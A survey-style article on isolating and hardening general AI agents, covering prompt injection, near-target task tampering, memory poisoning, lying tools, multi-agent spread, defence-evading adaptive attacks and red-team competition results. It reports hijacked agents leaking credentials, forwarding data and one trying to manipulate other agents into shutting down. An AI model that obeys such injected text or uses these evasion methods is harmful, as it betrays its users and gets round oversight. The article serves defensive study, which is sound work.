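# Sandboxing and adversarial robustness in the design of general AI agents

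## What does it mean to isolate an agent, and to make it robust?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings, deciding what to do next and acting through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. In current agents, a large language model (LLM) makes these decisions. A general agent's makers do not fix its task in advance, so the same program may answer letters and reconcile accounts. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, some of whom may want it to work against its user.

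Isolating an agent means limiting what can reach it and what it can access. A robust agent still behaves as intended when hostile input reaches it anyway. Isolation is the older practice, and operating systems, browsers and phones all use it to confine untrusted programs. Research on robustness at first dealt largely with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture slightly, and later expanded to language models.

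### The loop of a general agent

The programmer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in detail. The program waits for an event, such as an incoming message or a scheduled alarm. It then fetches any stored information that seems relevant, including the conversation so far, the user's preferences and notes from earlier tasks. It adds this to its standing instructions and a description of its tools, and passes the whole text to the model, which writes the next step. If that step is a request to use a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the text, and the model reads everything again before continuing. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches its step limit.

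The model can affect the world only through tool calls, which other software carries out and can block. But the makers' instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all reach the model as a single stream of text, and nothing in that stream forces the model to follow one part and treat another only as information. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, compares this with the flaw behind decades of database break-ins, in which programs ran text from outsiders as commands. Because the agent works in a loop, a sentence it reads at the third step is still in the stream at the tenth, and if the agent saves that sentence to memory, it may reappear a month later.

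Generality exposes an agent to more attacks. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a general agent has no such developer or fixed program, only a request in plain language that may change halfway through. Each new kind of task gives the agent new sources to read and new tools to use, and the more powers its user has granted it, the more harm it can do if misled. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes on new abilities from public marketplaces, is an extreme case. Pirch and colleagues counted over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in it about half a year after its release, though some of that count must reflect the scrutiny that a very popular project attracts.

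### An assistant that pays the bills

Suppose an assistant reads its user's email, books travel and pays bills. *Agentic Email* (2026), a note on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, reports that people already let agents read all their mail, send some replies unsupervised and accept or decline meetings. The assistant receives a message in the name of the electricity company, asking that future payments go to a new bank account.

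Swindlers have long sent such messages to human clerks. Against an agent, the message can work in two ways. It may be a lie that leads the assistant to pay a genuine bill into the wrong account. Or it may contain an instruction to change the payee, which the model follows as though the user had written it. Text that makes a language model follow an adversary's instructions is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when, as here, the text arrives in content the agent reads. Both the lie and the injected instruction are adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone constructs to make a model behave wrongly. The difference matters because a model that never followed instructions in an email could still act on the lie. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, also argues that false data can corrupt the details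 of a tool call even when the agent ignores every outside instruction.

The security company Blue41, which sells protection against such attacks, describes a similar case at a European bank, where text in the description of a transfer reached the bank's AI assistant and influenced its answer to the customer.

A defence can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the adversary controls, knows and wants, and what the defender assumes to be safe. For the assistant it might look like this:

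| Part of the assistant's world | Who shapes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Adversary controls it |
| Travel sites and the results that tools return | Their owners, and people who post on them | Adversary controls some of it |
| The assistant's stored notes | The assistant, out of what it has read | Suspect after any hostile message |
| The user's typed requests | The user | Trusted, unless someone deceives the user |
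| The language model | Its developer | Fallible |
| Operating system, sandbox, payment check, list of payees | The user and the software's makers | Trusted |

The adversary here wants money or, failing that, the contents of the mailbox. They can write to the user and edit some web pages, which NIST calls resource control. They cannot change the model's training or parameters, and they have not broken into the user's computer. It helps to specify whether they know which model the assistant uses, because anyone who can run the same model can test the attack in private as often as they like.

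*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is stricter about the model than the table is. It makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour and treats the model as a possible attacker of the boundary that confines it. Its reasoning is that an agent acting on its own error or bad aims requests the same forbidden actions as an agent under an outsider's control, so a good check doesn't need to distinguish between them.

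### What each defence does when the other fails

A robust assistant reads the message, recognises that the change of payee came from an email and not its user, and asks the user before doing anything.

An isolated assistant may believe a deceptive message telling it to pay a new account, but it runs in a sandbox. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a controlled environment that keeps software from using system resources without authorization. For an agent, those resources are files, networks, credentials and other programs. This assistant has no bank password and can pay only through a gateway that accepts payees from a list the user keeps. When it tries to pay the new account, the gateway rejects the payment. Containment means using sandboxes and other boundaries to limit an agent's possible effects, whatever it tries to do.

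*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, called the blast radius. Robustness reduces the likelihood, while isolation mostly limits the damage. If the gateway caps total payments to unfamiliar accounts at $500 a month, the fraud can cost no more than that, even if every fraudulent message deceives the model.

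An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows the boundary's value when robustness fails. A researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a prompt that buried a request to send out login credentials among routine setup steps. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. That rate is for one well-made prompt, not for deception in general. The model's defences had little to act on because they rely on user intent, and the request came from the user. Controls on where the agent could send data, or a boundary that kept the credentials out of its reach, would have prevented the leak every time.

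The opposite case, in which the boundary holds but does not cover the route the attack takes, is at least as common. Users do change electricity suppliers, so the assistant may have the authority to add a payee. The gateway then passes honest and fraudulent changes alike, and preventing fraud depends on whether the model can tell them apart. Anthropic had the same problem when hidden instructions in a file led its desktop agent to upload other files to a stranger's account on Anthropic's own service, an address the sandbox had to leave open for the product to work. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the general problem. An agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be delivering the summary its user wanted or stealing the document, and a simple fixed rule struggles to separate the two. The paper concludes that neither fixed rules nor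 the model's own judgement is enough alone.

A boundary can also protect both the agent from adversaries and the world from the agent. To protect the agent, an assistant might read mail only from known senders, or keep separate memories for separate users. To protect the world, the most important measure against data theft is egress control, meaning rules on where data may go from inside a sandbox. Both kinds of protection have drawbacks. An assistant that never reads a stranger's mail cannot deal with a hotel it has not used before. A boundary can also block legitimate monitoring. When Anthropic ran its desktop agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), corporate customers found that their security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing, and Anthropic could offer them only event logs to read afterwards.

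### Three principles from computer security

By the mid-1970s computer scientists had written down most of the rules that people now apply to agents, and three of those rules matter most.

Least privilege means that a program holds only the permissions its task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies this to agents and adds that the permissions should change as the task does. While the assistant is looking for flights, it should be unable to pay the electricity company, because it has no need to. Deriving the permissions from plain language is difficult. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs access only to that page and its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. Wiping the agent's working text and restarting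 with new permissions is safe but throws away its progress, while adjusting the permissions with a stranger's words already in that text gives the stranger a chance to influence the adjustment. "Sort out this month's bills" is harder still, because it does not name the payees.

Complete mediation means that every action goes through a check that cannot be bypassed. The component that does the checking is called a reference monitor. Díaz and colleagues explain that at Google, software outside the model intercepts each request for a tool and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. In their example, it blocks any purchase over $500 and asks about purchases between $100 and $500. These rules would let through any number of fraudulent $90 invoices unless another rule capped the total. The monitor also needs the details of the action that its rules refer to. If the assistant pays through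 a programming interface, its request includes the payee and the amount. If it pays by clicking on the bank's website, the monitor receives only a click's position on the screen and cannot apply a rule about payees.

Asking the user for permission is a weaker check than it looks. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is little evidence that users were careless, but Anthropic also reports that people paid less attention the more requests they saw.

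The last principle is to keep the trusted base small. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For the assistant, this includes the operating system, the sandbox, the gateway and the list of payees, and a flaw in any of them is a possible way through. A smaller base is easier to inspect and gives attackers fewer targets. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that the model belongs outside the base because its refusals are probabilistic. If a monitor blocks 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can still search for the 1% that get through. Using another model to guard the first, or to write its permissions, puts a model back into the base.

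Agents often fall short of this in practice. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular OpenClaw-type agents and found that all four enforced file access controls at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so no barrier protected the controls from that text. Maturity matters as well as size. At Anthropic, the mature, widely used isolation software held up, while a proxy the company had built itself failed.

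### How strong is a claim of safety?

Claims about these defences come in three strengths, and headlines tend to blur them.

The weakest is a measured failure rate. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, which the attacker tunes against the defence. Repetition alone could explain the increase. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A failure rate is therefore of little use without the number of attempts, and attackers can make a great many through an inbox. The rate also applies only to the attacks tested. NIST warns that such evaluations can miss weaknesses that an adversary with more time, money or luck would find.

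A guarantee under stated assumptions can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which no test can do. If the list of payees is correct, the gateway's code has no exploitable flaw, and no payment can bypass the gateway, then no email can make the assistant pay an account that is not on the list. The guarantee does not cover anything outside its terms, such as paying the wrong amount to the right company or leaking an itinerary, and it no longer holds if any assumption is false. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that enforcing a policy perfectly does not show that the policy captures what the user meant, and it regards capturing that intent as an open problem.

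The strongest claim would be a guarantee against every adversary, whatever they control, know or can compute. Theory suggests that a model by itself cannot provide this. NIST cites a result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Finding that prompt may take more effort than the attack is worth, so testing and training are still useful. Agents that learn as they go face a similar obstacle in traps, which are states from which a loss can never be recovered. If some possible worlds contain traps, no learner can guarantee low regret (how much less reward it earns than the best policy would have earned) in every world. NIST advises that designers may assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted input, and plan the rest of the system around that.

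## How do hostile inputs and environments reach an agent?

Hostile text can reach an agent through anything it reads that its user did not write, which is most of what a general agent reads. In *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues sort the attacks into six classes by target: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory, its actions, the interactions among many agents, and the human supervisor. They call the hostile content an "agent trap", which is different from the irrecoverable states that learning theorists call traps. They consider some attacks on perception and action fairly well understood, and attacks on groups of agents and on supervisors more theoretical.

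### What the agent reads and its user never sees

An agent often reads the HTML code behind a web page, including comments, screen-reader labels and text hidden by the page's styling, while a person sees the page as the browser displays it. Many emails also use HTML, so an email from the electricity company can look ordinary to the user but contain a paragraph that only the agent reads. Attackers can also hide text in the pixels of an image, or run a server that detects visiting agents and sends them a different page, so that a user who opens the link to check what the agent saw finds nothing wrong.

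Measured success rates for planted text depend heavily on what the experimenters count. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment by Verma and Yadav (2025) on 280 web pages, in which hidden instructions changed a model's summary in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. They also cite the WASP benchmark of Evtimov and colleagues (2025), in which simple injected text partly took over an agent in up to 86% of scenarios. Agents completed the attacker's goal far less often. For the bill-paying assistant, a count of partial takeovers might include runs in which it opened the bank's page and then stopped.

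### New orders, altered tasks and false facts

Suppose the user has asked the assistant to pay this month's $84 electricity bill. An attacker who can write to the mailbox can interfere in three ways.

The attacker can give the assistant a new instruction, such as to send the user's bank statements to an outside address. They can alter its existing task by telling it to pay $94 or use another account. They can also supply a false fact, such as the lie about the company's new bank account, which works without any instruction.

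Most tests of prompt injection have used instructions that divert the agent from its task. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, asked whether models resist these instructions only because they are so obviously out of place. For existing tasks, they had a language model write instructions that would leave the result almost right. They call this near-target prompt injection. In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50 to an account. The ordinary attack tells the agent to change the user's password, while the near-target versions tell it to start the payment a day late or to pay 51.

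Gong and colleagues tested ordinary and near-target injections on seven models, with three attempts per task, fixed in advance. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks, success rates were 1.5–5.9% for ordinary injections, 7.5–32.4% for near-target injections that led to a wrong result, and 2.8–12.8% for near-target injections that met a stricter test of harm. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a near-target attack counted as soon as the agent made the specified tool call, while an ordinary one had to change the state of the simulated world. But the gap was just as wide on document tasks, where one judge model scored everything. On those tasks, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.4% for ordinary injections and 33.0% for near-target ones. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, the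 rates were 3.2% and 36.7%.

The program that wrote these attacks could see the user's request and a correct answer, which a stranger sending an email cannot. But a stranger could still guess some requests, such as an electricity company's customer asking to pay a bill.

### When the tools lie

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that contain no instructions. In what they call adversarial environmental injection, the attacker controls only what the agent's tools return. Their test software intercepts the tools' results and changes them before they reach the agent. They ran it more than 11,000 times on five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

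In an experiment by Zhan and colleagues, agents judged whether claims were true, using a search tool that returned ten passages. Without interference, they reached a wrong verdict 7.9% of the time. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, and five raised it to 57.9%, excluding cases in which an agent declined to answer. False passages in the flat style of a news agency misled the agents more often (54.8%) than passages full of statistics and citations (42.4%). The researchers also report that agents rejected true claims twice as often when the wording was cautious, though their percentages imply only about 15 true claims per model.

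The other experiment wasted the agents' time with fake academic papers that cited one another in circles. The experimenters inserted these into a network of 9,878 real papers, and the agents followed references through it. Agents entered the circles in 59.1% of runs, and about half of their retrievals in those runs were of fake papers. Llama-3-70B had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it used its tools properly in only 8 of 450 runs, and it reached the fakes in 7 of those 8. The email assistant might similarly follow a supplier's help pages that keep referring it to one another until it runs out of steps, leaving the bill unpaid.

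Zhan and colleagues then repeated the tests on five newer models, with 100 scenarios each. When five of the ten passages were false, these models gave a wrong verdict 42.5% of the time on average. In the other test, they entered 72.7% of the circles. The two models that false passages misled least, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, also entered the fewest circles. These results don't support the trade-off suggested in the paper's abstract, that resisting one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other. Still, a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong verdict only 26.3% of the time but entered 58% of the circles.

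The agents in these experiments had no second source to consult, so the figures measure how readily a model accepts what its tools return. An assistant that can compare the new account number with last year's bills should do better.

### Why filters miss altered tasks and false facts

A common defence is to scan incoming text for suspicious instructions and delete them before the agent reads it. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested this and six other defences in a November 2026 benchmark from Amazon. All of its attacks tamper with the task in hand. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. Its user has told it to take the refund from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99 and has written the evidence accordingly. The benchmark keeps the wrong refund the same and varies the belief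 that the buyer's text works on:

| What the buyer's text targets | What the buyer writes | Success with no defence | Success with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds the $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A smaller refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system cannot process a smaller sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
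| The meaning of a figure | The $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The state of the world | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The rates are averages over five models (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) and 90 cases. Each model faced each of 1,343 such attacks once. The filter, part of a system called DRIFT, uses a language model to find and remove injected text.

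On the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, the filter completely removed 78–85% of the attacks on the agent's goal but only 26–34% of the attacks that falsified figures and facts. A false total looks like a true one, and filtering out every statement about money would leave an agent unable to settle a refund. Training a model to treat outside text purely as data has the same problem, because the falsehood is in the data the agent needs.

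Rules about which tools the agent may use helped even less. With Progent, which enforces such rules, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% with no defence. The agent needs the refund tool for its work, so the rules allow the call even when the amount is wrong. The payment gateway has the same gap, because its list of payees would not stop a $94 payment on an $84 bill. Only CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, kept the success rate of every type of attack below 2%, but agents using it completed only 13% of legitimate tasks.

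Zhang and colleagues propose defining injection by authority instead of wording. Text is an injection if it is an attempt to decide something that its author has no right to decide. A buyer may say why they want a refund, but the amount should come from the order record. By this test, a stranger's email should never set a supplier's bank details, however it is phrased. The test is easier to apply in the benchmark than in real use, because every user request in the benchmark specifies the authoritative source, while a real user may write only "sort out this month's bills".

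### How memory turns one success into many

A hostile input can persist in an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misstates a user's preferences so that the agent forwards an outgoing invoice to a stranger. An agent without memory would make this mistake once, but one that stores the false preference may forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context window.

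This attack works only if the agent writes the false note to memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. The agent has to write the note only once, and each later task is another chance for it to retrieve the note and act on it.

Yang and colleagues put hostile text into a single tool result, then had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. They tested five memory systems, four of which stored all or part of the text nearly every time. With one system, A-MEM, the agent obeyed the text in 25% of the sessions where it first appeared and in 21% of all later tasks. The test sequences averaged between seven and eight later tasks, so one hostile message led to about 1.6 later hijacked tasks, compared with 0.25 in the first session. When a model rewrote the text to suit the memory system, the share of later tasks hijacked rose to 44%. The agent's records of its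 own hijacked actions also went into memory, which created more ways for the text to reach the agent again.

Testing an agent one session at a time can miss this. With another memory system, Graphiti, the rewritten text worked immediately in only 4% of runs but on 9% of later tasks. A full memory gives some protection, because a hostile note competes with everything else in it. After the experimenters loaded each system with about 50 sessions of innocent conversation, the agent obeyed on at most 5.3% of later tasks. That highest rate was with Memora, where 45% of sequences still included at least one hijacked task.

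An attacker can also plant a false memory about the user that affects what the agent does in later sessions. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested documents designed to make an assistant record, for example, that its user always uploads exported files to a certain address. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 meant to influence its later actions. When a later session retrieved a planted memory, models acted on it as the attacker intended in 60–89% of tests. Because models differ in how often they store these memories, the best time to stop the attack seems to be when the memory is written. This works less well when separate software writes the memories after the conversation, because the model then doesn't choose what is stored.

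Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found an average attack success rate of about 50% across two agents, and report that existing defences against prompt injection do not solve the problem. Agents retrieve their notes without checking the source, so they treat text from a stranger as part of their own records. Pulipaka and colleagues also cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender team on people planting recommendations in assistants' memories for profit, which suggests that the method is already in use outside research.

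*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira, David Bau and colleagues, describes first-hand an attack on running agents. The agents ran in a laboratory but had real email accounts, files, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. A researcher who did not own one of the agents, Ash, got it to save a link in its memory file to a "constitution" that the researcher could still edit. The researcher could then change Ash's behaviour without accessing its memory again, and did so by adding "holidays", each with its own customs, which looked less suspicious than plain rules. On one holiday, a supposed security test day, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down.

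### From the agent's actions to other agents

Data theft becomes possible when an agent reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send messages. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents all three, and the email assistant has them by design. Franklin and colleagues report that, in simulated banking tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) planted simple messages that got agents to email account details and addresses to an attacker about 20% of the time.

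Franklin and colleagues also summarise a case involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant. According to the case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), a single crafted email got past Copilot's internal classifiers and caused it to send all the privileged text it was working with to an attacker-controlled destination on Teams, Microsoft's own messaging service. An egress rule that allows traffic to the supplier's own services would not obviously have stopped it.

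When an agent can start helper agents or pass work to others, hostile text can affect those agents too. Franklin and colleagues imagine a code repository that tells a visiting agent to start a "critic" whose instructions the attacker has written. They cite experiments by Triedman and colleagues (2025) only as early evidence that this is feasible, because those experiments tested a slightly different attack, in which hostile content made the agent in charge of a group route work through agents that the user had never meant to involve. The news site The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, takes the 58–90% success rate from those experiments and gives it as the rate for attacks of the critic kind.

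Hostile text also looks more trustworthy when one agent passes it to another. If the email assistant sends a summary of the bill to a separate bookkeeping agent, the bookkeeping agent receives the false bank details from an agent it works with. Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed that a prompt in an email can copy itself from one assistant to the next, making each one leak its user's data. In a simulation by Gu and colleagues (2024), one doctored image in one agent's memory spread through conversations between pairs of agents until almost all of them misbehaved.

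Attackers might also split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces that several agents put back together, or publish one false financial report that causes many similar trading agents to sell at once. The evidence for such attacks is thinner, and much of it comes from older trading software or simulations. Tests are starting to appear. The benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has test categories for all six classes, including one for tacit collusion between agents.

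### The person who approves

A user who has to confirm a new payee may still miss the fraud, because the user sees the assistant's account, which the assistant took from the hostile email. "Your supplier has changed banks" is more convincing from one's own assistant than from a stranger. Franklin and colleagues cite an incident report in which hidden text led summarising tools to present the steps of a ransomware attack as repair instructions. They expect later attacks to wear reviewers down with requests, or to give them technical summaries that a non-expert would simply approve.

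How well the user's approval protects against an attack therefore depends on which software writes the confirmation request. If the payment software fills in the confirmation screen itself, with the account number and a note that the user has never paid this account before, the attacker's email cannot influence what the user reads on it.

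## How often do attacks on current agents succeed?

Published success rates for prompt injection range from 0% to nearly 100%, sometimes for the same model. Models differ, but much of the spread comes from how researchers choose their attacks and what they count as a success.

### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the adversary's goal, so measuring it requires a way to tell when an attack has succeeded. In AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks, ordinary code checks the state of the environment after the agent stops, for instance to see whether money has moved. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, chose AgentDojo partly because such a check distinguishes an agent that sent an email from one that only said it did. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in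 *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that when a language model judges success, an attack may fool the judge too, and they checked their own successes by hand.

An attack success rate means little without a measure of how useful the agent is, because an assistant that never makes payments can't be tricked into making a bad one. Researchers measure an agent's utility, the share of legitimate tasks it completes, both with and without an attack. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these figures for eleven models that anyone can download. The attack was a single message written to look as if it came from the user. On Reflection's version of AgentDojo, it succeeded against Inkling 1T in 43.4% of episodes and cut the model's utility from 83.5% to 51.2%. It succeeded against Nemotron 3 Ultra in only 1.2% of episodes, compared with 3.1% for Reflection's own model, Beam. But with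 no attack, Nemotron 3 Ultra completed only 60.8% of its tasks, compared with 87.6% for Beam, and it completed 21.7% on a second set of tasks, so some of the attacks on it presumably failed because it did so little.

Reflection's attack was static, meaning that nobody adapted it to the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not carry out the attacker's goal in any of 949 episodes. Even if those episodes were a fair random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and that limit applies only to this one message.

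A model that resists a static attack can still be vulnerable to an adaptive one. A short paragraph telling Beam to treat tool results as data reduced the static attack's success rate from 3.1% to 0.3%. Reflection also hired Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, to attack Beam with an automated attacker called Shade, which had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios at least one did. Gray Swan ran Beam inside different agent software, so the difference in results may not be due to the attacker alone.

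### What repeated attempts add

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is 9.5% after 100 attempts, passes 50% at attempt 693, and reaches 63% after 1,000.

In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, 100 adaptive attempts succeeded only 5–6% of the time, although blind repetition at the same 0.1% per attempt would give 9.5%. This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 1-in-70 chance of working in 7% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 5.3% of scenarios, and further attempts can't raise that above 7%. These numbers are invented and others would fit too, but any such mixture with the same average gives a total below 9.5%.

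Attackers succeed more when they learn from earlier attempts. An attacker who can see how the agent responded can improve the next attempt, and one who finds a message that works can send it to thousands of mailboxes. The success rate for a single attempt can overstate or understate the danger from a persistent attacker.

The formula overestimated how often attacks would succeed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the blog Superalign, which quotes Anthropic's tests, attacks on an agent operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 99% by the 24th. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. These percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have covered as few as 14 scenarios. When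 the same model worked as a programming agent with a limited set of tools, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

### When the attacker studies the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

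All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how close they come to working, and uses the best to produce the next batch. One version uses the target model's internal parameters to calculate which wording changes would help, though the researchers found this unreliable. A second has a language model rewrite the most promising candidates. A third uses the scores to train the model that generates the attacks. The fourth relies on people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online contest.

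| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Idea | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark off outside text, repeat the user's request after it, or add a protective prompt | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Teach the model to resist similar attacks | 100%, 100% and 96% |
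| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Have a separate model flag hostile text | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden test that hostile text would disturb | 100% and 95% |

Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Gong and colleagues also used fixed attacks when they measured a low success rate for ordinary injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, so their result is weak evidence of how often an attacker who adapts would succeed.

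Attacks on MELON show what adapting to a defence involves. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. It flags any action the agent takes both times, because that action must have come from the tool results rather than the user's request. A search run without any details of this scheme still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find texts that triggered the action only in the normal run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model full details of the scheme, it wrote texts that told the agent to behave differently if it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

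The detectors failed because many successful attack texts read like routine company policy. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of legitimate mail.

These results show that a determined attacker can defeat each defence, but they show much less about how much effort and computing power that takes. The researchers assumed ample computing power and gave the search attack the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email would not see. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. None of the 12 defences limits what the agent can access, so the results don't show how well sandboxes or payment checks work.

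Automated attacks also miss weaknesses that people find. On a subset of the tests, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in every scenario. A robust defence must survive automated attacks, but Nasr and colleagues point out that no experiment of this kind can prove a defence robust.

### Two competitions and their headline figures

Gray Swan also runs public competitions that pay people to attack agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the paper reports a headline success rate of 100%.

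*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a later competition. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two headline figures measure different things, so comparing them could wrongly suggest that agents became at least ten times safer in a year. The 100% figure is the share of targeted harmful behaviours that participants got every model to show at least once, however many attempts that took. The 0.5–8.5% range is the share of attempts that succeeded. Measured per attempt, the success rate was about 3.4% in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. For the first competition, the 2025 paper also gives an average of 12.7% per user session, so the same results can be reported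 as 3.4%, 12.7% or 100%.

Comparing the two competitions by the number of behaviours on which participants broke each model suggests some progress. In the later one, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 behaviours in the final results but Claude Opus 4.5 on only 13. However, they made only about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 320 per behaviour, while the 2025 contestants averaged about 1,900 per behaviour for each model. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so more attempts might have broken Opus 4.5 on more behaviours.

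The two competitions also had different rules. The 2025 competition allowed direct attacks, in which the attacker chats with the agent, and indirect ones through outside content. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as making an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The later competition allowed only indirect attacks, and in nearly every scenario an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. If the agent had done so but mentioned it to the user, the attack would have failed.

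Unlike a stranger writing to the bill-paying assistant, participants in the later competition could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they needed to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable these agents are within a single turn. That seems right when it comes to what attackers know, but the rates may understate what a skilled and persistent attacker could achieve. A few strong contestants produced a large share of the successes, and the average attempt was probably much weaker than theirs.

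Gray Swan now repeats the competition with new scenarios and newer models, because attacks on old models soon go out of date. Reflection AI lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker often doesn't know which model an assistant uses, so it matters whether an attack that works on one model also works on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 of its models and two more. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. In the 2025 competition, too, attacks transferred far better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong.

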